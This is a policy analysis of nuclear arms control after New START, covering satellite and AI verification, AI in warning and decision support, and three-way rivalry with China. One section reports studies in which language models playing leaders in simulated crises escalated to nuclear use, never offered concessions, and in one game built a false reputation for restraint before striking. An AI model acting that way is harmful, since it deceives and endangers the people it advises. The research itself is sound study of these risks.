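| Mark bombers and mobile launchers | Whether declared vehicles are at declared bases | Whether there are unmarked ones elsewhere |
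| Assign a fixed number of warheads to each launcher | A total for the treaty | The actual number |
| Uncover a missile's re-entry vehicles | The most warheads that missile could be carrying | Whether each object is nuclear |
| Watch storage sites by radar | Whether heavy vehicles have come or gone | What they carried |

Counting launchers is the most reliable step. Building a Minuteman silo meant digging a hole about 24 metres deep and leaving some 1,100 cubic metres of earth beside it. Over two months in 2021, several teams outside government found hundreds of new silos in northern China in satellite images. The factories that build submarines, bombers and mobile launchers are few and well known. Analysts can tell types of mobile launcher apart by their size and the number and spacing of their axles.

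To check whether a silo was loaded, the verifying country would choose the silo and give the owner a time window to open it. Commercial satellite images may not be sharp enough to show what is inside. In one commercial image of a submarine with its hatches open, five bumps in the tubes could be missile canisters or protective seals. American spy satellites produce images at least three times sharper, as shown by a classified photograph of an Iranian launch site that Trump tweeted in 2019. Even in a sharp image, an inflatable dummy might pass for a missile. Morić and Korda suggest that the owner could paint the missile's cover in a distinctive colour, light the inside of the silo, or put a radar reflector in an empty one.

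The owner might reload the silo after the satellite had passed. Loading a large Russian SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours and requires heavy vehicles, so the verifying country would need images more often than every 12 hours. Simulations suggest that commercial satellites already pass often enough.

Marked vehicles would be easier to track. The verifying country could check the code painted on each bomber against a shared database. Mobile launchers could carry either individual codes or a mark for their base. Individual codes would be better evidence, because with only a base mark, the verifying country couldn't tell that the same truck had appeared at two bases on different days. New START's inspectors also had trouble with mobile launchers. After learning of an inspection, Russia had an hour to lock down the base, which was often long enough to drive launchers out.

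### Choosing a number or counting the cones

With a counting rule, neither government would have to expose its warheads, but the total would depend heavily on how many warheads the rule assigned to each missile and bomber. Suppose a treaty counted every missile as carrying its maximum load, which is three warheads for a Minuteman III and eight for an American submarine missile, and counted each bomber as one, as New START did. The deployed American force would count as 1,200 + 1,760 + 43 = 3,003 warheads. Washington would have to scrap about half its missiles or ask for a ceiling about twice as high as New START's.

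Suppose the rule assigned one warhead to each Minuteman III, five to each submarine missile and one to each bomber. The total would be 400 + 1,100 + 43 = 1,543, just below New START's limit. But if the United States loaded its reserve warheads, those missiles could carry about 2,560 without changing the treaty total. A rule based on current loads would therefore limit launchers but not the warheads added to them later. Counting every missile at its maximum load would cover those additions, but it would also count warheads that the two countries have not deployed and may not own.

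Alternatively, countries could use satellites to check how many warheads a missile carries. The verifying country would name a missile, and the host would uncover its re-entry vehicles when a satellite passed over. Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers the Americans used under New START made it difficult to be sure a Trident missile held no more than eight warheads. Morić and Korda think a display for satellites would need no such covers, because a camera hundreds of kilometres up could not capture design details. They also expect that governments could agree to more checks each year, since a display disrupts a base less than a visit does. With 30 random displays a year, one year of checks would be at least as likely to expose extra warheads as three years of New START inspections.

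New START's inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was non-nuclear when the host declared it so. A satellite cannot do this, so a missile with four warheads and two decoys would have to count as carrying six warheads. This would stop a host from keeping a warhead out of the count by calling it a decoy, but countries that rely on decoys to get past missile defences might object to having them counted as warheads.

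Clouds would also be a problem, because counting re-entry vehicles requires a camera rather than radar. If clouds cover the site for the whole window, the host has to arrange another display. The verifying country should then choose a different missile, because the host has had time to alter the first.

### Watching the storage sites

Morić and Korda would monitor stored and short-range warheads by watching the ground around the bunkers. A radar satellite measures small changes in the distance to the surface by comparing echoes from two passes. The echoes match where nothing has moved, but a lorry's tyres disturb the ground enough to spoil the match, so its tracks can appear even if no satellite was overhead when it drove past. The satellite company ICEYE used this method to reveal military vehicle tracks near Yelnya in Russia before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

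The host could make the tracks clearer by covering access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, which a lorry would move. It could also put concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors, so anyone removing warheads would need heavy equipment and more time. Fresh snow would spoil the match everywhere, which is a serious limitation at Russian sites in winter.

If a treaty banned undeclared heavy traffic, any unexplained track would justify a question. The track wouldn't show whether the lorry had carried a warhead or a generator, and Morić and Korda accept that a country could probably move a few weapons unnoticed. Their plan also needs inspectors for a first round of visits to sites declared to hold no warheads, before satellites take over. These inspectors would not go near any weapons.

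### What AI does with the images, and where it fails

Analysts could not study all these images by hand. Maxar, a single commercial operator, collects about 80 terabytes of them a day, according to *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024). Software can detect aircraft in an image, distinguish bombers from transport planes, and compare two images to show what has moved. Morić and Korda include a demonstration of all three tasks on radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, increasingly uses AI to analyse its own surveillance data, according to the Stimson Center.

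Software can easily spot large aircraft on a runway, but it does much worse at telling apart objects that look alike. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a test of image models on civilian infrastructure, included three kinds of electrical substation, for which the best scores were 0.39, 0.33 and 0.46 out of 1. A model would score 0.39 if it found 39 per cent of the substations of one kind and was right 39 per cent of the times it reported one. Most of the models tested were designed for satellite images with pixels about ten metres wide, so a treaty verifier with sharper images should do better. But sharper images would not help with a launcher that looks the same whether its missile is nuclear or conventional.

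Developers also have few pictures of nuclear sites with which to train recognition software. *SAMChat* (2025), a model that recognises air-defence missile sites, started with a list of coordinates compiled by satellite-image enthusiasts. A military imagery expert checked the pictures, and civilian scenes were added to train the model to avoid false alarms. Air-defence sites are common enough for this to work. There are far fewer warhead stores, and a program trained on Russian ones might overlook a Chinese one with a different layout. Silos are less of a problem because their designs are fairly similar across countries.

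One possible remedy is to generate the missing pictures, as Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024) tried in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) reviews experiments in which models trained on synthetic images consistently did worse than those trained on real ones. Software that needs fewer examples may be more promising. *Earth AI* (2025) describes a Google model that can find objects without being given labels for them in advance. Google tested it on two public collections of images that mostly show ordinary objects such as ships and storage tanks, so the results are only weak evidence of how well it would find disguised missile launchers.

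A government that wants to cheat can also arrange what the satellite photographs. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), which tests software for detecting very small nuclear explosions, notes that the verifying country fully controls only the training of its models. Satellite monitoring has the same weakness. A cheating government could train a similar program, try different covers and decoys on it, and use whichever ones fooled it.

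### Five violations among 2,000 sites

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a program checks 2,000 sites, five of which are in violation. If it detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant sites, it will flag, on average, 4.5 of the five violations and about 20 of the 1,995 compliant sites. Only about 18 per cent of its alerts will be correct.

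Analysts can then study sharper images of the flagged sites. Suppose they recognise 90 per cent of the real violations and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the false alarms. For the last row of the table, suppose instead that a quarter of the false alarms also mislead the analysts, perhaps because an innocent building looks like a warhead store.

| Stage | Violations flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Alerts that are right |
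|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 4.5 | 20 | 18% |
| After analysts check | 4.05 | 1 | 80% |
| After analysts check, with shared mistakes | 4.05 | 5 | 45% |

Human reviewers remove most of the false alarms, but they cannot recover violations that the software missed, and they wrongly dismiss some that it flagged. Together, the software and reviewers miss about one violation in five. Deception would make this worse. If better camouflage cut the software's detection rate from 90 per cent to 30, the software would flag on average 1.5 of the five violations, and only 7 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

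The software is still very useful for deciding where to look. Suppose a treaty let the verifying country demand a close look at 20 sites a year, and a close look always showed whether a site was in violation. If the country chose the 20 at random from all 2,000, it would find an average of 0.05 violations a year, or one every 20 years. If it chose them from the software's alerts, it would find about 3.7 in the first year. It should still choose a few sites at random, so that a government with good camouflage could not rule out a check.

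Countries can disagree over how many on-site inspections to allow. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Seismometers could detect many underground events but could not always distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Image software would create a similar demand for inspections, since every alert that analysts could not resolve would be a reason to request one.

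The number of false alarms is also a problem. If the program ran every week and made new errors each time, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, and somebody would have to examine them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that cuts at the State Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Energy Department's nuclear nonproliferation office have reduced the country's ability to carry out a new agreement.

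These errors matter much less in verification than in targeting. A verifier who suspects a lorry can wait a week for another image, while an attacker has minutes and wastes a warhead if the lorry isn't carrying a missile. A verifier can also tolerate missing one launcher in 100, since one extra missile hardly changes the balance, but an attacker who misses one may be struck in return. The same program could therefore be good enough to support a treaty but far from good enough for a disarming strike.

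### Persuading the accused government

When software finds a possible violation, the accusing country has to convince its rival, or at least its own allies, even though they cannot inspect the software. Two-party agreements usually have no neutral inspectorate to settle a dispute. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counted 61 verification mechanisms in such agreements, and in 58 of them the parties checked each other.

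*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that existing treaty checks rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate for themselves. A Russian engineer can measure an open silo in a photograph. If an American program gave a 93 per cent probability that a lorry was a missile launcher, the engineer could not check the figure without the program and its training images, which Washington would be unlikely to share. Models that describe images in words have a related weakness. The review *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that the scientific value of their text depends on whether somebody checks it against the image and other evidence.

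It is probably best to use software to choose images and to base any accusation on the images themselves. Morić and Korda favour commercial images because a government can publish them without revealing what its spy satellites can do. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that realistic synthetic images raise doubts about authenticity, and an accused government could dismiss a genuine photograph as a fake. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on several commercial suppliers and receiving the same images directly from each.

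### Keeping the inspectors and dropping the limits

Morić and Korda would keep New START's numerical limits and do without most inspections. Michael Albertson, a former American official who worked on New START and is now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposes nearly the opposite in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t* (2026). He would keep inspections and treat the numerical limits as optional.

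Albertson's treaty would consist of data exchanges, notifications, inspections and meetings of a joint commission. It would last five years, with a possible five-year extension, and would cover Russia's new strategic-range weapons. Each side would declare its total nuclear arsenal, including stored and short-range warheads, and inspectors would visit storage sites to check the declarations. The treaty would either have no central limits or set them safely above New START's, so that the United States could respond to China's expansion. Albertson deliberately asks for no new verification technology and makes no special provision for AI. He argues that 15 years of pursuing lower numbers, new technologies and more participants have produced very little.

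Inspectors have a clear advantage over satellites in counting warheads. A person inside a storage site can count containers and might be allowed to take radiation measurements, neither of which is possible from orbit. Keeping inspections but dropping the limits would also remove one motive for cheating, because a government has less reason to hide warheads that it is allowed to have. It might still hide some to keep a rival from targeting them, or to appear weaker than it is before later negotiations.

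But a treaty without limits would let both governments load more warheads onto existing launchers, which Morić and Korda want to prevent. Each government would know what the other was adding, which might spare both from planning for the worst, but neither would have promised to stop adding warheads. Albertson accepts that trade-off because he thinks limits would be the main obstacle in negotiations. Morić and Korda see Russia's refusal to admit inspectors as the obstacle, and Putin's 2025 offer to keep the limits without the inspections supports their view. Albertson's treaty would also require more access than New START, whose inspectors could not enter warhead storage sites to check what Russia had declared.

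## How AI in warning and decision support bears on limits

Even if inspectors confirm that a country has 1,550 deployed warheads, its president could still have only ten minutes to decide whether to use them. If AI makes a mistaken launch more likely, two governments could comply fully with a treaty and still be in more danger than before. AI could also affect whether they sign a treaty, because a government that fears a fast attack may change the size and readiness of its forces.

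### One false alarm, from satellite to president

Suppose American and Russian forces have been fighting with conventional weapons in the Baltic for a week, and a faulty satellite sensor reports a missile attack that isn't happening. The stages below follow the American command system as *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it, but the software's part in them is hypothetical.

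1. An infrared satellite reports four heat sources rising from western Russia. Software compares them with records of past launches and labels them probable ICBMs.
2. Ground radars search the path that such missiles would take. One picks up faint echoes, and tracking software matches them to the satellite's report.
3. Officers judge whether the attack is real. A program that combines intelligence reports raises its estimate of an attack because Russian mobile launchers left their bases that afternoon. The launchers left because an American air strike had destroyed a radar nearby.
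4. Advisers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, brief the president. Software has ranked three responses by how many Russian weapons each would destroy.
5. The president decides. If the president chooses to fire, Strategic Command sends coded orders to silos, submarines and bombers.

Software is used at each of the first four stages, and an error at one can cause errors at the next. Satellites and radars can be used to check each other because they are unlikely to fail in the same way. Suppose each has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false report. If the failures are independent, the chance that both reports are false is 1 in 10,000. But here the tracking software used the satellite's report to interpret the radar's echoes. If that raised the chance of the radar confirming a false satellite report to 1 in 2, the chance of two false reports would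 be 1 in 200, and the president would still hear that two separate systems agreed. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns more generally that AI may give leaders false confidence in their understanding of a crisis.

Officers could stop the process at stage three by asking why the launchers had moved. Automation bias makes them less likely to ask, especially when they have only minutes. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI can flood leaders with information and amplify their blind spots.

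The ranking at stage four leaves out two sensible responses, telephoning Moscow and waiting to see whether anything lands, because neither destroys any weapons. Kimball worries that software will give commanders lists of options with similar omissions. The president can ask for an option that isn't listed, but would have to think of it under pressure.

An enemy could also deliberately cause a false alarm. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes how advanced AI might splice fake images into a satellite feed or imitate a senior officer in the nuclear chain of command. Cortino and Murphy add that a government might mistake an AI-assisted cyberattack on its command network for the start of a larger attack, and might blame the wrong country.

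The air strike that made the launchers move is a separate danger, because AI can speed up conventional war long before anyone considers using nuclear weapons. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using the Maven Smart System, an American targeting program, did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Suppose one target in 500 also serves the enemy's nuclear forces and planners fail to notice. They would hit such a target once every ten days at 50 strikes a day, and twice a day at 1,000.

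Kimball says India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but Perry World House mentions only Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the case is at most evidence that such attacks happen, not that they lead to nuclear war.

### How software could stop the same alarm

Better software might have ended this crisis at the first stage, by helping an officer discard the alert before anyone woke the president. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes programs that look for unusual patterns in sensor readings and could have identified the faulty satellite. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether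 it is a missile.

The best-known false alarm gives some support to both sides. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Better recognition software might have removed the alert before Petrov saw it. But if the software had made the same mistake, someone like Petrov would still have had to see that the attack made no sense. Agahi similarly cautions that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

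Software can also give a leader more time to decide. An ICBM fired from Russia takes less than 30 minutes to reach the United States. Suppose it takes 28 minutes, and that detection takes two, assessment eight, and sending the orders and launching the silo missiles five. The president then has 13 minutes to decide. If software halves the assessment time, the president has 17.

A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in 14 minutes. The slower process would take 15 minutes, not counting any time for the president to think, so the United States would have to absorb the attack before responding. The faster process would give the president three minutes to think. The president could use them to check the warning, but they would also make launch on warning possible, and planners might start to rely on it. Faster missiles could eliminate those minutes again. Cortino and Murphy expect hypersonic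 weapons, which are fast and can manoeuvre, to reduce decision time greatly.

Fewer false alarms would also change how people treat the ones that remain. Suppose ten false alerts a year reach senior officers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of convincing them that an attack is under way. The risk that they are fooled is then about 1 per cent a year. A filter that removes nine of the ten alerts cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent. But officers who see only one alert a year, from a system they know to be reliable, may be more inclined to believe it. If that alert is ten times as likely to convince them, the risk returns to 1 per cent. The remaining alert is also likely to be the one that looks most like an attack. Filtering therefore helps most if officers keep practising on convincing false alarms.

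### Plans and deployments

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) says that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says that American early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, and treats decision support as a possible later use. By that account, stages one and two of the false alarm resemble existing systems, while the software in stage four is still a plan.

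American commanders have said publicly that they want more AI in warning and decision support. The Modern War Institute reports that in March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AI would be added in a "tailored" way to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has told an intelligence conference that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst could, giving leaders earlier warning. Correll also wants decision-support and wargaming tools that model missions quickly. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes him as saying that the United States is "not where we need to be yet", and reports his assurance that AI will not replace humans for key decisions.

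Air Force and Space Force officers also want AI to speed up decisions and help orders reach their destination, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats, a use close to stage three.

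These plans may take years to carry out. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on protecting command networks from cyberattack. The department is concentrating on conventional planning, intelligence and office work. Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb AI much more slowly than companies improve it, because they must also change their training and routines.

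There is less public evidence on Russia, and most of it concerns older automation. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system designed to pass launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cut off the leadership. It is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed torpedo that would carry a nuclear warhead. Neither system is evidence that Russia uses machine learning to assess warnings. The Modern War Institute calls Russia's position on human control more ambiguous than that of the United States or China.

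China's best-known commitment is its 2024 agreement with the United States that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not cover what software informs the decision. In contributions to a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, China wrote that all countries must manage the security risks of AI, and Russia proposed a definition of such weapons and legal limits on them. Those statements were about weapons in general, so they give an American planner little help in judging how China or Russia would process a warning of attack. New START's data exchanges did not cover that either.

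### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Researchers can't test these systems in a real nuclear crisis, so some have tested language models in simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

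| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against the other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, by accident |

At least one side reached the tactical nuclear level in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

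GPT-5.2's play changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It lost every game against the other models without a deadline but won three-quarters of those with one. In one game, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes near the deadline. It described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into all-out war.

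The 95 per cent figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. It appears to count any action ranked at or above tactical use, including a threat of strategic attack, which Claude described in one game as "staying below actual nuclear use". The scoring also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a model that made a concession would usually have moved closer to defeat.

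Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that the scenarios varied along with the deadlines, so the deadlines alone may not explain the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. Newer models have also replaced all three models, as he expected.

A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, and the combined share of threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The models answered single multiple-choice questions and earned no points for outdoing an opponent, which probably explains much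 of the difference from Payne's results.

The models' inconsistency may matter more for decision support than their average aggressiveness. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. An adviser who asked such a tool only once could receive a recommendation that it would reverse if asked again. Models also chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

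The benchmark also asked whether a country should cooperate with arms control agreements, and the only choices were to cooperate or not. GLM chose not to cooperate 72 per cent of the time and Gemini 69 per cent. When the researchers repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on conditions. A treaty with verification also makes cooperation conditional, so the high rates of non-cooperation may be due more to the format than to the models.

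### What these games say about a tool that advises a person

Experiments with people leave open the most important question, which is how a model's advice affects a person's decisions. Payne describes a study in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and human national security experts the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes in how the researchers framed the crisis strongly affected the models' choices. Because the study compared models with people, it doesn't show whether a person advised by a model would reject a bad recommendation or accept it because of automation bias.

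Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz studied the use of AI in nuclear threats. Their survey experiments, which Payne also summarises, suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people think the leader is less able to back down. They return to the subject in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). If they are right, a government has a reason to automate retaliation even if it knows this is dangerous.

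Some of the findings probably carry over to an advisory tool. A model that never picks a concession from a list of options may also not suggest one when an adviser asks it to draw up the options. The sensitivity to deadlines is also a concern because a missile warning always comes with one, so testing the tool in peacetime with no time limit could make it look safer than it is.

Other findings probably don't carry over to real advisory tools. Payne's models had to choose an action every turn and could win, whereas a real tool might only sort radar tracks or estimate fuel supplies. It would also have its own instructions and data, and Jensen and colleagues stress that such a system could behave differently from the models they tested. They had no human answers for comparison, and they recommend experiments in which people and models work together. The simulations justify testing advisory tools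 carefully, but until someone runs those experiments with experienced officers, they don't reliably show how likely such a tool is to start a war.

### Launch on warning and the size of arsenals

A government that fears a fast disarming attack can build more missiles, or it can plan to fire the ones it has before the attack destroys them. Only building more missiles requires a higher treaty limit.

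The country in the earlier example wants 20 missiles left after an attack that would destroy 80 per cent of them. If it waits for the attack to land, it needs 100. If it adopts launch on warning and has a one-in-two chance of firing everything in time, an average of 60 per cent of its missiles either escape or survive, so it needs only 34 to keep the average above 20. Launch on warning could therefore make a low ceiling easier to accept.

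The average is misleading because only about seven of the 34 missiles survive if the warning fails. A cautious government that wants 20 to survive even then still needs 100, and it might also adopt launch on warning. It would then resist a low ceiling and be more likely to fire by mistake. China's new silos would suit this kind of planning, because satellites can locate them and an early launch would get the missiles out before the silos were hit.

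AI could make a government more or less inclined to build a larger arsenal. Better warning makes launch on warning more dependable, which might tempt a government to rely on it instead of building more missiles. Fear that a rival could fake or block the warning makes it less dependable and strengthens the case for a larger force. More reliable communications would also help by assuring leaders that they could still give orders after an attack, so they could wait before launching, provided enough of their weapons would survive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* argues that dependable command systems reduce the pressure for hair-trigger alerts and "use it or lose it" decisions.

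A frightened government might also automate its retaliation. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". Some American analysts have proposed an AI-enabled system of this kind for the United States. Automating retaliation requires no extra warheads, so a country could do it within any ceiling set by a successor to New START.

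The arithmetic is also a problem for people who want both smaller arsenals and an end to launch on warning, such as Kimball and the Nobel laureates who met in Rome. A country that needs 34 missiles under launch on warning would need 100 if it promised not to launch on warning. It could keep the smaller force only if more of its missiles would survive an attack, for example because they were on submarines or because a treaty had left its rival with too few warheads to attack them all. A cap on the rival's forces might therefore have to come before the promise, or together with it.

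There is little direct evidence that AI in warning systems has changed any government's position on limits. Since New START expired, Washington, Moscow and Beijing have argued mostly about China's arsenal, short-range weapons and who should make cuts first. A defence ministry privately worried about speed might still ask for a higher limit and cite one of those issues instead.

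## How much of the deadlock comes from rivalry, missile defence and China's buildup

The issues the three governments argue about in public may be enough on their own to prevent a treaty. If so, AI is at most a minor cause of the deadlock, and neither better verification software nor safer command systems would persuade any of them to negotiate.

### The three arsenals in 2026

The United States and Russia still have far more warheads than China, but China has nearly caught up in launchers.

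| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Long-range warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | 1,670 | 1,796 | up to 34 |
| Long-range launchers and bombers | 663 | 540 | about 490 on land |

The American and Russian warhead estimates come from Kristensen and colleagues, and the Chinese ones from Kristensen and Korda. The second row leaves out about 100 American bombs at bases in Europe. Russia's launcher figure is from its last treaty declaration, in September 2022. China's figure adds 350 new silos to about 140 older land-based launchers, as counted in the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. It leaves out submarines and bombers. The Pentagon believes only about 100 of the new silos hold missiles so far.

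The pace of China's buildup is less clear. Rubio expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To grow from 620 to 1,000 by the end of that year, it would have to add about 76 a year. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it added about 20 in 2025, and American intelligence agencies also think production has slowed. At 20 a year, China would not reach 1,000 until 2045. But one year's estimate is a poor guide, because nobody outside China can count its warheads, and American planners can see 350 silos that China presumably means to fill.

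### Why three ceilings do not fit together

Suppose three countries have 10 warheads each, and each wants at least as many as the other two combined. The first builds up to 20. The second now needs 30, the third needs 50, and the first needs 80. The three are never all satisfied at once.

If the countries have *a*, *b* and *c* warheads, the first wants *a* ≥ *b* + *c* and the second wants *b* ≥ *a* + *c*. Substituting the second condition into the first gives *a* ≥ *a* + 2*c*, which is possible only if *c* is zero. The same reasoning applies to each pair, so all three countries are satisfied only if every ceiling is zero.

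No government has formally demanded this much, but milder demands also conflict. Suppose the United States wants to match Russia and China combined, while Russia wants to match the United States. If Russia has 10 warheads and China has 3, the United States needs 13. Russia then needs 13 too, so the United States needs 16. Again, both demands can be met only if China has no warheads. If Russia also insists on matching British and French warheads, the gap between the two demands grows.

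The practical effect of this depends on the size of China's force. If the United States and Russia each deployed New START's limit of 1,550 warheads, the United States would need about 2 per cent more to match Russia and China combined, given China's 34 deployed warheads. If China deployed 1,000, the United States would need 65 per cent more. Negotiators in 2010 could ignore China because its arsenal was small. The problem has become urgent because of China's buildup, not simply because a third nuclear power exists.

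A government that only wants to be able to retaliate has less reason to match other countries' arsenals. Suppose each of three countries has 100 single-warhead missiles, and two of them attack the third with all 200 warheads. If the third country's missiles are in silos and each attacking warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, one missile survives on average. If they are on submarines that nobody can find, all 100 survive, and equal limits of 100 suit all three countries. The three-way problem is therefore worst for countries whose weapons can be found. If AI makes more weapons easy to find, it will make rivalry over numbers harder to settle.

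The United States also wants forces that can do more than retaliate. In *No Losers*, Perkovich, a nuclear policy scholar, describes the American view that the United States must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and defeat both if deterrence fails, whereas each of them has to deter only the United States and its allies. Some American strategists want more warheads to aim at China's new silos. Aiming two at each of the 350 silos would take 700 warheads, or 45 per cent of New START's ceiling. Perkovich says that supporters of an American buildup have no plausible way to stop Russia and China from building up in response.

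### What each government asks for

Washington wants China to join the negotiations and wants a treaty to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons. The US complaint about Russia's short-range weapons goes back to 1991, when President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced parallel cuts that were not legally binding. DiNanno says the United States kept its side while Russia modernised and expanded its short-range forces. When the Senate approved New START, it asked for a follow-on agreement to cover these weapons, but no administration has managed to negotiate one. Satellites are least able to count short-range weapons, so Washington is asking for broader coverage where verification is weakest.

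American politics is a further obstacle. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and Perkovich thinks polarisation has made it unlikely that enough elected officials would support any deal that Moscow or Beijing could accept. Past administrations won votes by promising money for new weapons, but such promises also give the other side something new to worry about.

Russia links arms control to Ukraine, missile defence and the British and French arsenals. Putin raised Ukraine and the two European arsenals when he suspended New START in 2023. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that some Russian officials would rather save arms control as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine, while American officials would not want to secure a treaty by making concessions that helped Russia win the war. Each side also fears that if it seems eager, the other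 will demand more. Weisiger also argues that governments have to want a deal before it matters whether they can verify one, and he doubts that today's leaders have had a fright like the one the Cuban missile crisis gave their predecessors.

These demands apply more to a new treaty than to a temporary standstill. Putin's 2025 offer to keep New START's limits for a year did not require a settlement in Ukraine or British or French participation, but he warned that American interceptors in space could undo it.

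China bases its position on having a smaller arsenal than the United States. In 2020 the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department said that China would join talks only if the United States agreed to cut its arsenal to a level similar to China's. He also defended "a certain degree of ambiguity" about warhead numbers as necessary for China's nuclear strategy to work, Lo reports in *American hostility means China can’t come clean on its nuclear arsenal*.

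Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University traces this attitude to China's history as the weaker party. China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. In 1963, before China's first test, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test. Beijing called it a "big fraud", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*. China signed a ban on all tests in 1996 after conducting 45, compared with 1,050 for the United States. Wu says in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that the ban held China at a lower technical level, especially in warhead reliability and design.

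Many Chinese officials concluded that stronger countries use arms control to hold China down. Beijing has therefore put building a force that can retaliate ahead of reassuring rivals, and has kept that force secret. The secrecy keeps rivals unsure whether a first strike would destroy China's small arsenal, and that uncertainty has long protected it. But the secrecy also makes even notifications and data exchanges, which don't limit weapons, look risky to Beijing.

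Wu thinks China should learn from the Cold War that reassurance can serve its own interests, and should place more weight on reducing risks as its forces grow. But he doubts that Chinese strategists will accept this until they believe their weapons could survive a first strike. He wants Washington to help by limiting its own offensive and defensive forces and accepting that each country is vulnerable to the other. This would require Washington to give up an advantage before China had promised anything, which is hard to reconcile with Rubio's insistence on negotiating from strength.

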